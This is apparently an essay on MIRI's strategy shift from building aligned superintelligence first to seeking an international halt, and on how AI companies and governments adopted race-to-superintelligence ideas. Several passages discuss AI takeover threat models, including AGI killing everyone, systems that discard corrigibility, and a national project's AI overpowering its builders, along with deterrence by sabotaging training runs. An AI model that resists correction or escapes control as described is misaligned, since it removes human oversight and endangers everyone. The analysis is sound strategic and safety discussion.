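METR's first estimate of the doubling time, in March 2025, was about seven months. The table compares it with the estimate from November 2026.

| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
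|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.35 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 100 times |

If the leader's horizon is 27 hours, a rival three months behind has a horizon of about 15 hours, and a rival a year behind has one of less than three hours. With the two-year lead that Yudkowsky wanted for an adequate project, the leader's horizon would be a hundred times longer than its rival's. No developer is known to have a lead close to two years.

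Faster progress makes a given lead worth more, but a longer time horizon is not a decisive strategic advantage. An AI that can complete 27-hour projects half the time does not by itself enable its developer to disarm a state or stop competitors from buying chips. Competitors can also make up for part of the difference by running more copies, dividing large tasks into small ones, or hiring people to correct mistakes.

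Christiano estimated that a small group with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. If productivity rose in proportion to the time horizon, which is a very generous assumption, the group would need about 13 more doublings than its rivals. That is a lead of four years at 3.6 months per doubling, or nearly eight years at seven months. The leading AI companies have far larger budgets and would need a smaller multiple, but a three-month lead would still leave them well short.

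This calculation assumes that everybody improves at the same rate. If a leader's better AI speeds up only its own research, the lead will grow. Suppose the leader starts three months ahead and doubles its horizon every 3 months, while its rival still takes 3.6. After a year, the leader's horizon is 2.8 times as long as the rival's, and the rival would need more than five months to reach that level. If the leader doubles every 1.8 months instead, its horizon is 18 times as long after a year, and it is 15 months ahead. The second premise of the classical argument, that the gain stays inside one project, depends on which of these cases is closer to the truth. The lead grows slowly if AI helps a little with research and the leader's discoveries soon leak. It could grow much faster if AI comes to do most of the research and the company keeps its best models to itself, even though progress would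 never look like a jump.

The leading developer also has to use some of its lead for safety, and faster progress does not make the lead last longer. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a safety method that shortens it by 10% uses up about two weeks of a three-month lead, and one that halves it sets the developer back 3.6 months, which is more than the whole lead. This is a good reason to look for safety methods that reduce capability very little, as Christiano did. It is also a reason for competitors to slow down together, because a developer with a three-month lead would fall behind if it alone spent a year on safety work, but a year's delay by everyone would leave the order of the race unchanged.

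## Why did MIRI abandon the plan?

Between 2018 and 2024, MIRI lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. It decided that an international halt had better odds and came to ask for a delay by everyone, reversing its position on the third bridging premise, that stopping everyone is not feasible. It kept its beliefs about how powerful AI would become and how hard alignment was, and a gradual takeoff was not the reason for the change.

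### Research behind closed doors

In November 2018, a year after it listed steps that included building a minimal aligned AGI, MIRI was still working on the technical problem. MIRI's *2018 Update* introduced a new research program based on ideas from Nate Soares, Benya Fallenstein and Yudkowsky. Most modern AI depends on gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's numbers in training. The three researchers wanted a replacement that was just as widely useful but that people could understand from the start, though they didn't expect it to be able to classify pictures of cats any time soon.

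Soares called the aim "deconfusion", by which he meant learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. At ten, he was confused about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. At twenty he could think about it clearly because he had learned the better concepts that later mathematicians worked out. He thought people were still confused in this way about "optimization" and "aiming" an AI at a task, so even developers who cared a great deal about safety could not be precise enough.

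MIRI also decided to keep most of its results private unless somebody made a case for releasing them. A better understanding of alignment might help people build AGI sooner, and Soares doubted that anyone could tell in advance which results would do so. Some might resemble interval arithmetic, which computes upper and lower bounds on an answer and so makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. Publishing a result like that would be harmless. Others might resemble probability theory, which cannot recognize a cat by itself but was central to developing programs that can. Researchers had also noticed that they avoided whole areas of thought when they expected to publish, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats.

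MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to hire people, raise money and get useful criticism. It also said it was not trying to persuade anyone, because plenty of other groups were doing outreach and it thought its advantage lay in research.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the program had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. One reason was that they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard they thought alignment was. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue the research. MIRI's leaders were no more hopeful about other researchers' alignment work. They did not suggest that takeoff would be slower than they had thought.

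Soares was unsure whether the research failed because of how MIRI carried it out, because the subject was too difficult, or because the underlying theory was wrong. Another team could correct poor execution but not a false theory. Because the research was secret, outsiders could not judge which explanation was right or try to repair the work. The failure is therefore good evidence that MIRI could not solve the problem this way in three years, but much weaker evidence about what anyone else could do.

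### A necessary act with no one to carry it out

In June 2022, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He no longer asked for proofs or for an AI with ideal values, and would accept an AGI that could carry out a pivotal act with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not think alignment was impossible in principle. He guessed that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without one, they would have to find the methods themselves, and they could not learn from a failure that killed everyone.

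He still thought the leading project had to perform a pivotal act, because he expected five other groups to become able to destroy the world within two years of the first group that could. Recognizing the danger would not be enough, because if DeepMind discovered that its AI was planning to kill people and refused to run it, Facebook's AI laboratory might still build a fatal one two years later.

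But neither kind of AI that MIRI had considered for the job looked workable to Yudkowsky. A sovereign would have to learn what people really value, which he thought was far too complicated to get right on the first try. The alternative was a corrigible AI, one that lets people correct it or shut it down even though this interferes with its goals. He compared building one to teaching a system that has mastered arithmetic to answer, as an exception, that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might learn to give that answer in training and then drop the exception when given unfamiliar problems. He considered this approach less hopeless than the first, but still lethal.

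He also rejected the idea that people could simply decide not to build AGI. Graphics processors were everywhere and researchers kept publishing better algorithms, so weaker and weaker groups would become able to build it. Even if every powerful group held back, that would only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide. He mentioned this exception in 2022 to show how hopeless the idea was, but nine months later he proposed something close to it.

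### Why people had dismissed a halt

In December 2022, Katja Grace asked in her AI Impacts essay why people who feared extinction had given so little thought to slowing AI down. She imagined a conversation in which some people set out to design a godlike, perfectly good AI, work on it for fifteen years and give up. When others suggest trying to prevent the dangerous AI instead, the first group replies that coordinating so many people would be delusional. Grace objected mainly to this double standard, writing that Yudkowsky would have given up in 2005 if he had treated obstacles to alignment the way people treated obstacles to a slowdown.

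She listed many reasons for the neglect. Besides the worry that reckless developers or China would take the lead, some people thought that a slowdown would gain only a few years or that persuading the public was impossible. Safety researchers had friends at AI companies and needed their goodwill. Steven Byrnes, for example, had argued that a campaign for regulation would fail and would make AI researchers see safety researchers as enemies. A few people also hoped that aligned AI would arrive in time to save their own generation from death.

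Grace answered that people often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the disease killed about half a million people a year. Many countries have avoided cloning human beings without needing a treaty. These examples show that restraint is fairly common, but they are easier cases than AI. Nobody expected cloning to let a country dominate its neighbors within a few years. People did expect that kind of power from nuclear weapons, and several countries built them.

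She therefore looked at the race itself. In her simplest model, two players each choose whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is also a probability p of a disaster in which both players lose 10 units. The average results for one player are:

| | The other builds | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −1 − 10p | 9 − 20p |
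| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

Grace worked out the case where p is 50%. If the other player builds, a player loses 6 units on average by building and 10 by holding back, so building is better. If the other player holds back, a player loses 1 unit by building and nothing by holding back, so holding back is better. By the same formulas, a player should build whatever the other does if the risk is below 45%. Between 45% and 90%, each should do what the other does, and above 90% neither should build.

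The exact thresholds depend on invented payoffs, but the three ranges help explain what a campaign for a halt has to do. It has to convince governments that the risk is high, because a government that thinks the risk is low will race. Governments in the middle range also need a way to check that their rivals have stopped. A halt can work without enforcement only in the highest range.

Grace also thought a few years of delay could help a lot. Researchers could use the time, relations between countries might improve, and public opinion can change quickly, as it did at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. She was only tentatively in favor of slowing AI down, and mainly wanted people to consider it.

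### From research to policy

In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky (2023) replied in TIME magazine with *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He thought making superintelligence safe could easily take thirty years or more. He wanted governments to agree to stop large training runs worldwide indefinitely, close the big computer clusters, track every graphics processor sold and limit how much computing power anyone could use to train an AI. They would lower the limit as algorithms improved and make no exceptions for governments or armies. He argued that if a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data center, other countries should be willing to destroy it from the air.

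Friends had told him that when people outside the AI industry first heard about the risk, they said that maybe nobody should build AGI. This gave him "a tiny flash of hope". He found the reaction saner than what he was used to after twenty years of trying to persuade people inside the industry.

MIRI changed its priorities that year, and its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained the change in January 2024. Its first priority was now policy, and it sought an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. Communications would support that effort, and research would probably rank below both. If governments were not ready for a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to impose a halt later.

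Bourgon's two main reasons were that MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time and more hopeful about persuading people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible that developers could reach AGI with few or no new algorithmic ideas. Meanwhile, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, had warned the public about AI. The heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. Bourgon had attended a Senate forum where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking guests how likely they thought doomsday was. MIRI still considered success very unlikely, but every other plan it knew of looked worse.

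These reasons fit the view that MIRI did not abandon the plan because it came to expect a slower takeoff. If anything, GPT-4 made some of its staff expect AGI sooner. MIRI kept its view of takeoff, but the events that gave it hope are more typical of a gradual one. The public became worried because it could talk to ChatGPT, which was nowhere near superintelligence. If one project had gone from obscurity to superintelligence in a few weeks, as in the local fast takeoff of the classical argument, nobody would have had the time or the evidence to organize a halt.

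MIRI still wanted humanity to build superintelligence eventually, and thought it would be an enormous tragedy if that never happened. Yudkowsky and Soares believed that people should use the halt to make themselves smarter, for instance by uploading human minds to computers, and then leave alignment to those smarter people. Wei Dai had suggested something similar in 2004. Yudkowsky's old objection was that AI would arrive first, but a long enough halt would remove that problem.

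One MIRI researcher disagreed with the new priorities and thought MIRI was still better suited to research than to public campaigning. The researcher thought it would achieve more in the next few years by influencing decision makers at AI companies and helping to write safety standards. Some outsiders predicted that MIRI would have little political influence and would only discourage people from technical work.

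### What replaced the plan

MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which speaks for itself and not for the whole organization, compared four possible futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). In the first, countries build an off switch and eventually use it to halt the most advanced AI work. In the second, the United States government races to build advanced AI and uses it to control AI development everywhere. In the third, private companies continue with little regulation. In the last, countries hold one another back by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. The team rated the risks as follows:

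| Scenario | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The second scenario resembles MIRI's old plan, with a government in place of a small, careful team. The project would have to keep its lead, align its AI, turn its technical advantage into a decisive one and avoid becoming a dictatorship. MIRI's team concluded that some of these tasks looked so difficult that attempting the project would be unacceptably dangerous. The team encouraged research on how such a project could recognize that it should stop.

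The ratings are judgments, and the hardest to accept is the low risk of war under a halt. That rating makes sense if all the major powers have agreed to stop. But a halt that some powers rejected could deserve a "high" rating, since Yudkowsky had wanted governments to be willing to bomb data centers and to accept some risk of nuclear war. The team acknowledged that a halt would be difficult to arrange, would delay the benefits of AI and was not a complete strategy. It thought the world might need decades of research before it could safely resume AI development.

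In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares took the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods and current understanding would kill everyone, whoever built it. The book became a New York Times bestseller, and some members of Congress told MIRI that it had influenced their thinking. A draft treaty appeared on the book's website at the same time, and MIRI's governance team expanded it into a proposed international agreement later that year. The agreement would create a coalition led by the United States and China to limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and forbid research that leads toward superintelligence.

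MIRI planned to continue this work in 2026, with a budget of about $8 million. It wanted to hire more people for communications and policy, spend less time on new material and help others explain the danger to their own audiences. It also intended to turn its general proposals into specific legislation, such as rules for monitoring chips. By then MIRI was doing little alignment research itself.

### Does a halt need everyone?

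In 2008, Yudkowsky called strategies that depend on everyone's cooperation unworkable, and a worldwide halt with no exceptions sounds like one. In 2023, he proposed enforcing the halt against countries that refuse, which would make it a majoritarian strategy, meaning one that needs most countries to cooperate but not all.

Readers of the TIME article discussed whether this could work without starting a war. One pointed out that Israel had bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007, and that neither attack led to a war. Another replied that in both cases a country with nuclear weapons had attacked one without them, and that nobody was proposing to bomb Russia. The precedents therefore support enforcement against small countries. Any nuclear power that can build advanced AI would probably have to join by choice, so a halt needs near-unanimous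 agreement among a few governments.

One critic thought that risking nuclear war might make sense for somebody who put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 99%, as he took Yudkowsky to do, but was insane for anyone who put it below 20%. The second claim seems too strong, because a person who thinks extinction is fairly unlikely can still accept some risk of war to prevent it. Suppose a halt would lower the chance of extinction from 20% to 5%, and a nuclear war would kill half of humanity. If all that matters is the expected number of deaths, the halt is worth it as long as it raises the chance of such a war by less than 30 percentage points. But this assumes that the halt works, and a war might destroy the agreement to halt without destroying everyone's ability to build AI.

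Better algorithms are another problem. Suppose training a dangerous AI takes 10,000 advanced chips today, and better algorithms halve that number every year. It would take about 300 chips after five years and about ten after ten years. Inspectors can find a building full of chips, but they would have great trouble finding ten. Yudkowsky's falling limit on computing power would have to keep pace with these improvements, so a halt that lasted for decades would also have to restrict research. Restricting research, some of which needs only a whiteboard, is much more intrusive than counting chips.

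Time may be the greatest difficulty. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that majoritarian campaigns succeed only over decades. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the fall of 2023, the median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years. MIRI answered that a serious but survivable AI disaster might change politics quickly, and that governments would act faster if somebody had already prepared the laws. This is a reason to draft treaties early, but it makes success depend partly on a disaster that might never happen.

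### Does the case need a sudden jump?

Clara Collier reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk and objected that its argument still depends on a sudden jump in capability. If AI improves in small steps, developers can learn from each system before building the next, so they do not have to get everything right at once. She also complained that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusions about hand-written programs in 2008 and about neural networks in 2025. The most capable AIs now learn from human writing, and she thought they might pick up human values from it.

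Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, responded to the complaint about neural networks by saying that Yudkowsky's case had never depended on how an AI worked inside. He said that any system powerful enough to end all wars or take people to the stars would be extremely hard to make safe, and harder still if nobody understood it. He compared this to playing chess against the program Stockfish, where it is easy to predict who will win but hard to predict the moves. The comparison explains how somebody can be wrong about the details and still right about the result. But it assumes that the AI is playing against humanity, and Collier was asking, in part, whether training on human writing prevents that. Another critic pointed out that an unsafe AI, even one that won, might make a deal with humanity instead of killing everyone.

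MIRI's position on sudden jumps goes back to the argument in *AGI Ruin* about the first critical try. However slowly AI improves, some system will be the first that could kill everyone, and if it does, people cannot learn from the failure. This argument requires a point of no return, but it doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. Yudkowsky also expected fast gains, and thought they could break many safeguards at about the same time. He compared this to human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to behave in ways that led to children, and this largely worked until a late burst of technology gave them contraception.

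A simple example shows how the two arguments differ. Suppose that once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, every further doubling of its ability brings a 5% chance of a fatal problem that no earlier system could have revealed. A single jump of ten doublings carries a risk of about 40%. Ten separate doublings carry the same risk if developers learn nothing from each one. But if they learn enough from each system to halve the risk of the next doubling, the total risk falls to about 10%.

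Collier is therefore right that the size of the steps matters, but small steps help only if developers have the time and ability to learn between them. Companies that release models as fast as they can may benefit much less. Someone who expects gradual progress could reasonably support slowing down for that reason, and could also support an off switch, since even a 10% risk justifies having a way to stop. Supporting an immediate halt that lasts for decades requires sharing more of MIRI's pessimism, in particular the belief that developers would learn too little from the steps before the fatal one.

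The halt would also work better in a gradual takeoff. Governments would have more time to see what was coming, and inspectors could look for the huge data centers that developers use to make steady progress. If a new algorithm suddenly produced a superintelligence on a few hundred chips, it might do so before inspectors had any reason to visit.

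## How much of the plan lives on in AI companies and governments?

By the time MIRI gave up its plan to build superintelligence first, people with far more money had taken up parts of the idea. Some AI companies argue that careful developers should be at the front of the field, and some advisers to the United States government want the country to reach superintelligence before China. Their plans differ from MIRI's on how large a lead the builder needs, whether anyone has to solve alignment before building, and what makes a builder trustworthy.

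### OpenAI and the fear of Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wanted "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reprints this exchange and many later ones.

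SIAI had reasoned similarly, but Altman wanted to use the resulting AI differently. In June he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", since he thought a future with widely distributed AI was the safest. This would have disqualified him by MIRI's later standards, because even the lowest level of Yudkowsky's scale for a trustworthy command requires that the people in charge not want an AGI in every household.

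Greg Brockman, another co-founder, explained in March 2016 that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. This is the majoritarian case from Yudkowsky's 2008 table, and it works only if no single hostile AI can destroy everyone. If one can, building the first AGI and sharing it widely gives more people the chance to cause a catastrophe.

Someone made this objection to Musk in January 2016 and sent him a blog post about the dangers of open AI research. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, answered that the post was about a hard takeoff. If one occurs, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, he said, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI. His two conditions are close to MIRI's beliefs about fast takeoff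 and the extra difficulty of Friendliness, and they led him to the same conclusion as MIRI about secrecy.

OpenAI's founders did not plan to solve alignment before they built anything. Altman wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement", and in an email that OpenAI later published, he proposed requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Yudkowsky would have wanted a check much earlier than release, because he thought a powerful AI could be fatal as soon as somebody ran it.

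OpenAI's founders also worried a great deal about who would be in charge. Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and accused it of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Brockman and Sutskever later told Musk that they shared his fear that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship". According to *OpenAI Email Archives*, they concluded that it would therefore be a bad idea to give Musk a structure in which he could become a dictator himself. They told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgment either.

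In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for precautions. As a partial remedy, it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The promise would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that keeps such a promise has low enmity toward its rivals and therefore less reason to cut corners.

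But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to building AGI, and a company that considers itself the most careful will rarely find a rival to assist. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that policy and safety advocacy would not be enough to influence what happened. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) still mentioned the promise to assist a rival, and added that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

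In April 2026, Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's newly published principles no longer included the promise to step aside, although the Charter was still on the company's website in June. Altman had recently compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things. He proposed, as he had in 2015, sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. By 2026 a promise to yield would also have accomplished less than its drafters hoped, because several companies were only months apart and the others would still be racing if one withdrew.

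### Did the warnings start the race?

Wei Dai's charge that MIRI's plan encouraged DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race has some support from Altman, who wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

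DeepMind's founders also had personal connections to Yudkowsky and SIAI. Shane Legg commented on Yudkowsky's blog posts before co-founding DeepMind in 2010. That year, he and Hassabis used SIAI's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to meet Peter Thiel, then one of SIAI's main donors. Thiel's fund became one of DeepMind's first investors.

These facts show that early advocates of Friendly AI helped the founders of both companies, but they could have done so in at least three ways:

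- They publicized the idea that AGI was possible and would decide the future. This could attract ambitious people as well as worried ones.
- They spread the inference that if nobody can stop AGI, the right people should build it first.
- They said they would build it themselves, which might have made others hurry to beat them.

The evidence is strongest for the first. Altman's list is mostly about getting people interested and helping them find money. An organization that had only warned about AGI could have had the same effect. If the harm came from this, people who campaign for a halt run some of the same risk, because they also have to tell the public how powerful AI could become.

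The second is plausible, since Altman goes from "we can't stop it" to "somebody better should do it first" within three sentences of his first email to Musk. But that inference is easy to make without help. Altman called his proposal a Manhattan Project, and the physicists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb before Germany had reasoned the same way.

There is little evidence for the third. In the emails, OpenAI's founders worry about Google, DeepMind and Facebook, which had the researchers and the computers. MIRI had neither, so nobody had to hurry because of it.

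OpenAI wanted to make AGI safer, but its plan to build AGI immediately intensified competition and drove up pay for the researchers who could build it. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's new researchers large counteroffers. OpenAI had offered its founding team $175,000 each, and the day after the launch it raised their salaries by $100,000. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, because he thought the smaller figure would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending.

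Nobody knows how much later the race would have started without the early advocates. Neural networks had become commercially valuable by 2012 and Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so large companies would probably have competed over AI anyway. The advocates may have made the race start a few years earlier, and may also be the reason that several of its leaders talk about extinction at all.

### Anthropic and learning at the frontier

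In 2021 seven OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites several former employees who said the group thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted to control such a powerful technology. Some said that personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei also played a part. OpenAI's founders had distrusted DeepMind in much the same way, so this was the second time that distrust of the leading AI developer had led people to start a new one.

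Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) rejects the idea of working out alignment in advance, continuing the position Amodei took against Yudkowsky in 2013. Anthropic thought that researchers make fast progress only in close contact with what they study, and that people who theorize without that contact may focus on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. It expected methods for finding and reducing safety problems to be very hard to plan in advance.

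Anthropic gave several reasons for running safety experiments on the largest models and not only on small, cheap ones. The most serious problems might appear only in AI close to the human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AIs argue against each other to help a person judge the answer. Researchers also have to see how a method changes as models grow, and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only people who have them can produce convincing evidence of the danger.

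Anthropic accepted that this created a difficult trade-off, because safety research at the frontier could speed up dangerous technology. It said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable. It also withheld from the public the first version of its model Claude, trained in the spring of 2022, and released later versions once the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed.

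This gave some people a stronger impression than the company may have intended. A summary in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, relays the charge that Anthropic's leaders caused early investors and staff to believe the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released models it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy.

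Anthropic meant its strategy to work in a range of scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods are largely enough to align AI. In the intermediate one, a catastrophe is plausible but enough scientific work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control an AI much smarter than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic's job would then be to prove this and warn others.

Anthropic pointed out that the pessimistic world might look like the optimistic one until AI becomes very powerful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts with a 20% belief in the pessimistic world, and that a year without signs of serious misalignment is 90% likely in that world and certain in the others. After three such years, the belief has fallen only to about 15%. Good behavior is therefore weak evidence, much as Yudkowsky had argued, and much depends on whether researchers can find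 better tests. Anthropic said it would act as though it might be in the pessimistic world until it had sufficient evidence that it was not, but it did not say how much evidence would be sufficient.

Unlike MIRI, Anthropic does not claim to need a lead large enough to stop everyone else. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the aim as a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and other companies come under pressure to match it. Amodei says explicitly that this does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

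The mechanism is believable for practices that are easy to copy, such as publishing a risk report. It should work much less well for those that require a large sacrifice. If a company delays its best model by a year, competitors have little reason to do the same, because they gain more customers by releasing their own. Amodei also acknowledges that being ahead gives a company more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field.

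Amodei also thinks about risk differently from Yudkowsky. He says people used to talk about building AI as if it were rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, which he considers wrong because developers' choices change the odds. Yudkowsky's deck of cards is a similar image, and the two views differ mainly over whether developers can lower the risk fast enough. If every new model carries the same risk, disaster eventually becomes nearly certain. But if the first model carries a 1% risk and developers halve the risk with each new model, the total never rises above 2%.

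So Amodei's answer works if safety improves faster than the danger grows. Mowshowitz (2026) judges the company similarly in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is doing well, despite some failures, if the problems are hard but within reach of its approach. If they are well beyond its reach, Mowshowitz thinks things look grim for everyone.

### Safe Superintelligence and the straight shot

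Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They called it a "straight-shot" laboratory because safe superintelligence would be its only product. It would not sell weaker models, so it would not have to rush a release to satisfy customers. The founders said they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead of them.

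This company resembled the SIAI of 2000 to 2010 more than any other company did. It had a small group of researchers, worked largely in private and meant to go directly to the final goal. But it treated safety and capabilities as problems to solve together through engineering and science, whereas MIRI wanted the theory to be far ahead before anyone built the system.

A straight shot has a drawback that tended to be overlooked in the classical argument. A laboratory that releases nothing has no users to discover its model's failures, so it must rely on its own tests, and the public has no chance to adjust. The laboratory loses little if takeoff is fast, because there would be no time to learn from early releases anyway. In a gradual takeoff, it gives up the chance to learn from them, which is one of the main advantages of going slowly.

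Sutskever moved some way toward this view. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually, and that even a company on a straight shot would release its system in stages. He argued that developers need to show people very powerful AI because it is hard to imagine. He still saw an advantage in staying out of the daily competition for customers. But a gradual, public release is much less like the single launch that MIRI had planned for.

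### A national project to get there first

Some people want a government to build the AI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. A national project could have advantages that MIRI lacked, such as money, chips and protection from spies. Its supporters would trust the project's leaders mainly because they come from a democracy, whereas Yudkowsky wanted leaders who understood how hard alignment was.

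*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for such a race is self-defeating. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected superintelligence to bring "complete dominance" over states without it, and Amodei, who in 2024 wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". For the sake of argument, the paper accepts two assumptions behind these views: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to protect themselves.

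If both assumptions are true, a race leads to three dangers:

1. **War.** A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the project before it finishes. It might try a limited attack, for example on data centers or chip factories, in the hope that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons.
2. **Loss of control.** An AI able to defeat the armies of the great powers could also defeat the state that built it. Racing leaves less time to make it controllable.
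3. **Concentration of power.** Whoever controlled the AI could use the same advantage at home, where courts, elections and legislatures might no longer be able to restrain them.

A state has to avoid all three dangers to win. If it had an 80% chance of avoiding each one, independently of the others, it would succeed only about half the time.

Their discussion of speed especially weakens the case for racing. If AI improves military power gradually, rivals can keep up or interfere, so nobody gains a decisive advantage. A national project therefore has reason to race only if AI capability jumps, which is also when people are most likely to lose control. MIRI had seen this connection and concluded that the builder must solve alignment first, but a state in a race would have to do so in a hurry.

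Katzke and Futerman's argument works only against people who accept both assumptions. A government might want to stay ahead of China in AI, as it does in other technologies, without expecting superintelligence to end the contest. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and point out that a general advantage does not require a race to superintelligence.

They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers that nobody races but will race if it expects the other to. Katja Grace's simple game shows how much trust holding back could require. With her payoffs and a 50% chance of disaster whenever anyone builds, a state should hold back only if it is at least 80% sure that the other will. If the chance of disaster is 70%, it needs to be only about 29% sure. Better inspections can therefore make up for some disagreement about the risk, and inspections can be less reliable if there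 is better evidence of the risk.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from ordinary commercial AI. That was a reasonable guess in 2024, but it has become harder to defend because the strongest models of 2026 come from companies that sell AI to the public. An inspector at one of their data centers would have to distinguish the work of serving customers from the work of training a more advanced model.

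### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to use force to prevent a national AI monopoly. They imagine an American project that gathers chips and top researchers in a desert compound. Satellites would easily find it, and China would try to disable it before the United States could either dominate the world or lose control of its AI.

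"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff in which rival states can sabotage each other's AI projects, and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that learns of a threatening project can respond in stages. It might begin by spying, then have an insider or a hacker quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers that control a data center's cooling or power, and finally bomb the building. A project has to survive every rival's attempts, since any one rival may be enough to stop it. Moving the chips deep underground would make construction take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

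If they are right, the second bridging premise is false for states. A careful project could be ahead of everyone and still be unable to keep its lead, because the lead would provoke the attack. This would apply even to an operationally adequate project. If its leaders wanted only to prevent a catastrophe, a rival government could not verify that and would have to plan for the possibility that they were lying or mistaken.

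Hendrycks and colleagues are also pessimistic about a voluntary halt, because armies want the capabilities that would trigger it and no one can yet verify that the others have stopped. They rely on self-interest instead, and think the standoff already exists as long as states recognize it. Like the halt Yudkowsky proposed in 2023, their scheme depends on a willingness to attack data centers. Yudkowsky wanted an agreement first, with force used against those who broke it, whereas in their scheme the threat of force comes first and gives states a reason to accept inspections and perhaps a joint off-switch.

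Deterrence by sabotage may be less stable than nuclear deterrence, which concerns a visible event, the launch of a missile. AI progress has no obvious equivalent. A government would have to decide that one more training run was intolerable although the last ten had not been, and it could easily act too late or attack an ordinary commercial project by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing this danger by agreeing in advance on which responses are likely, separating dangerous projects from consumer services, and building data centers far from cities. MIRI's governance team still rated the risk of war as high in a world that relied on sabotage.

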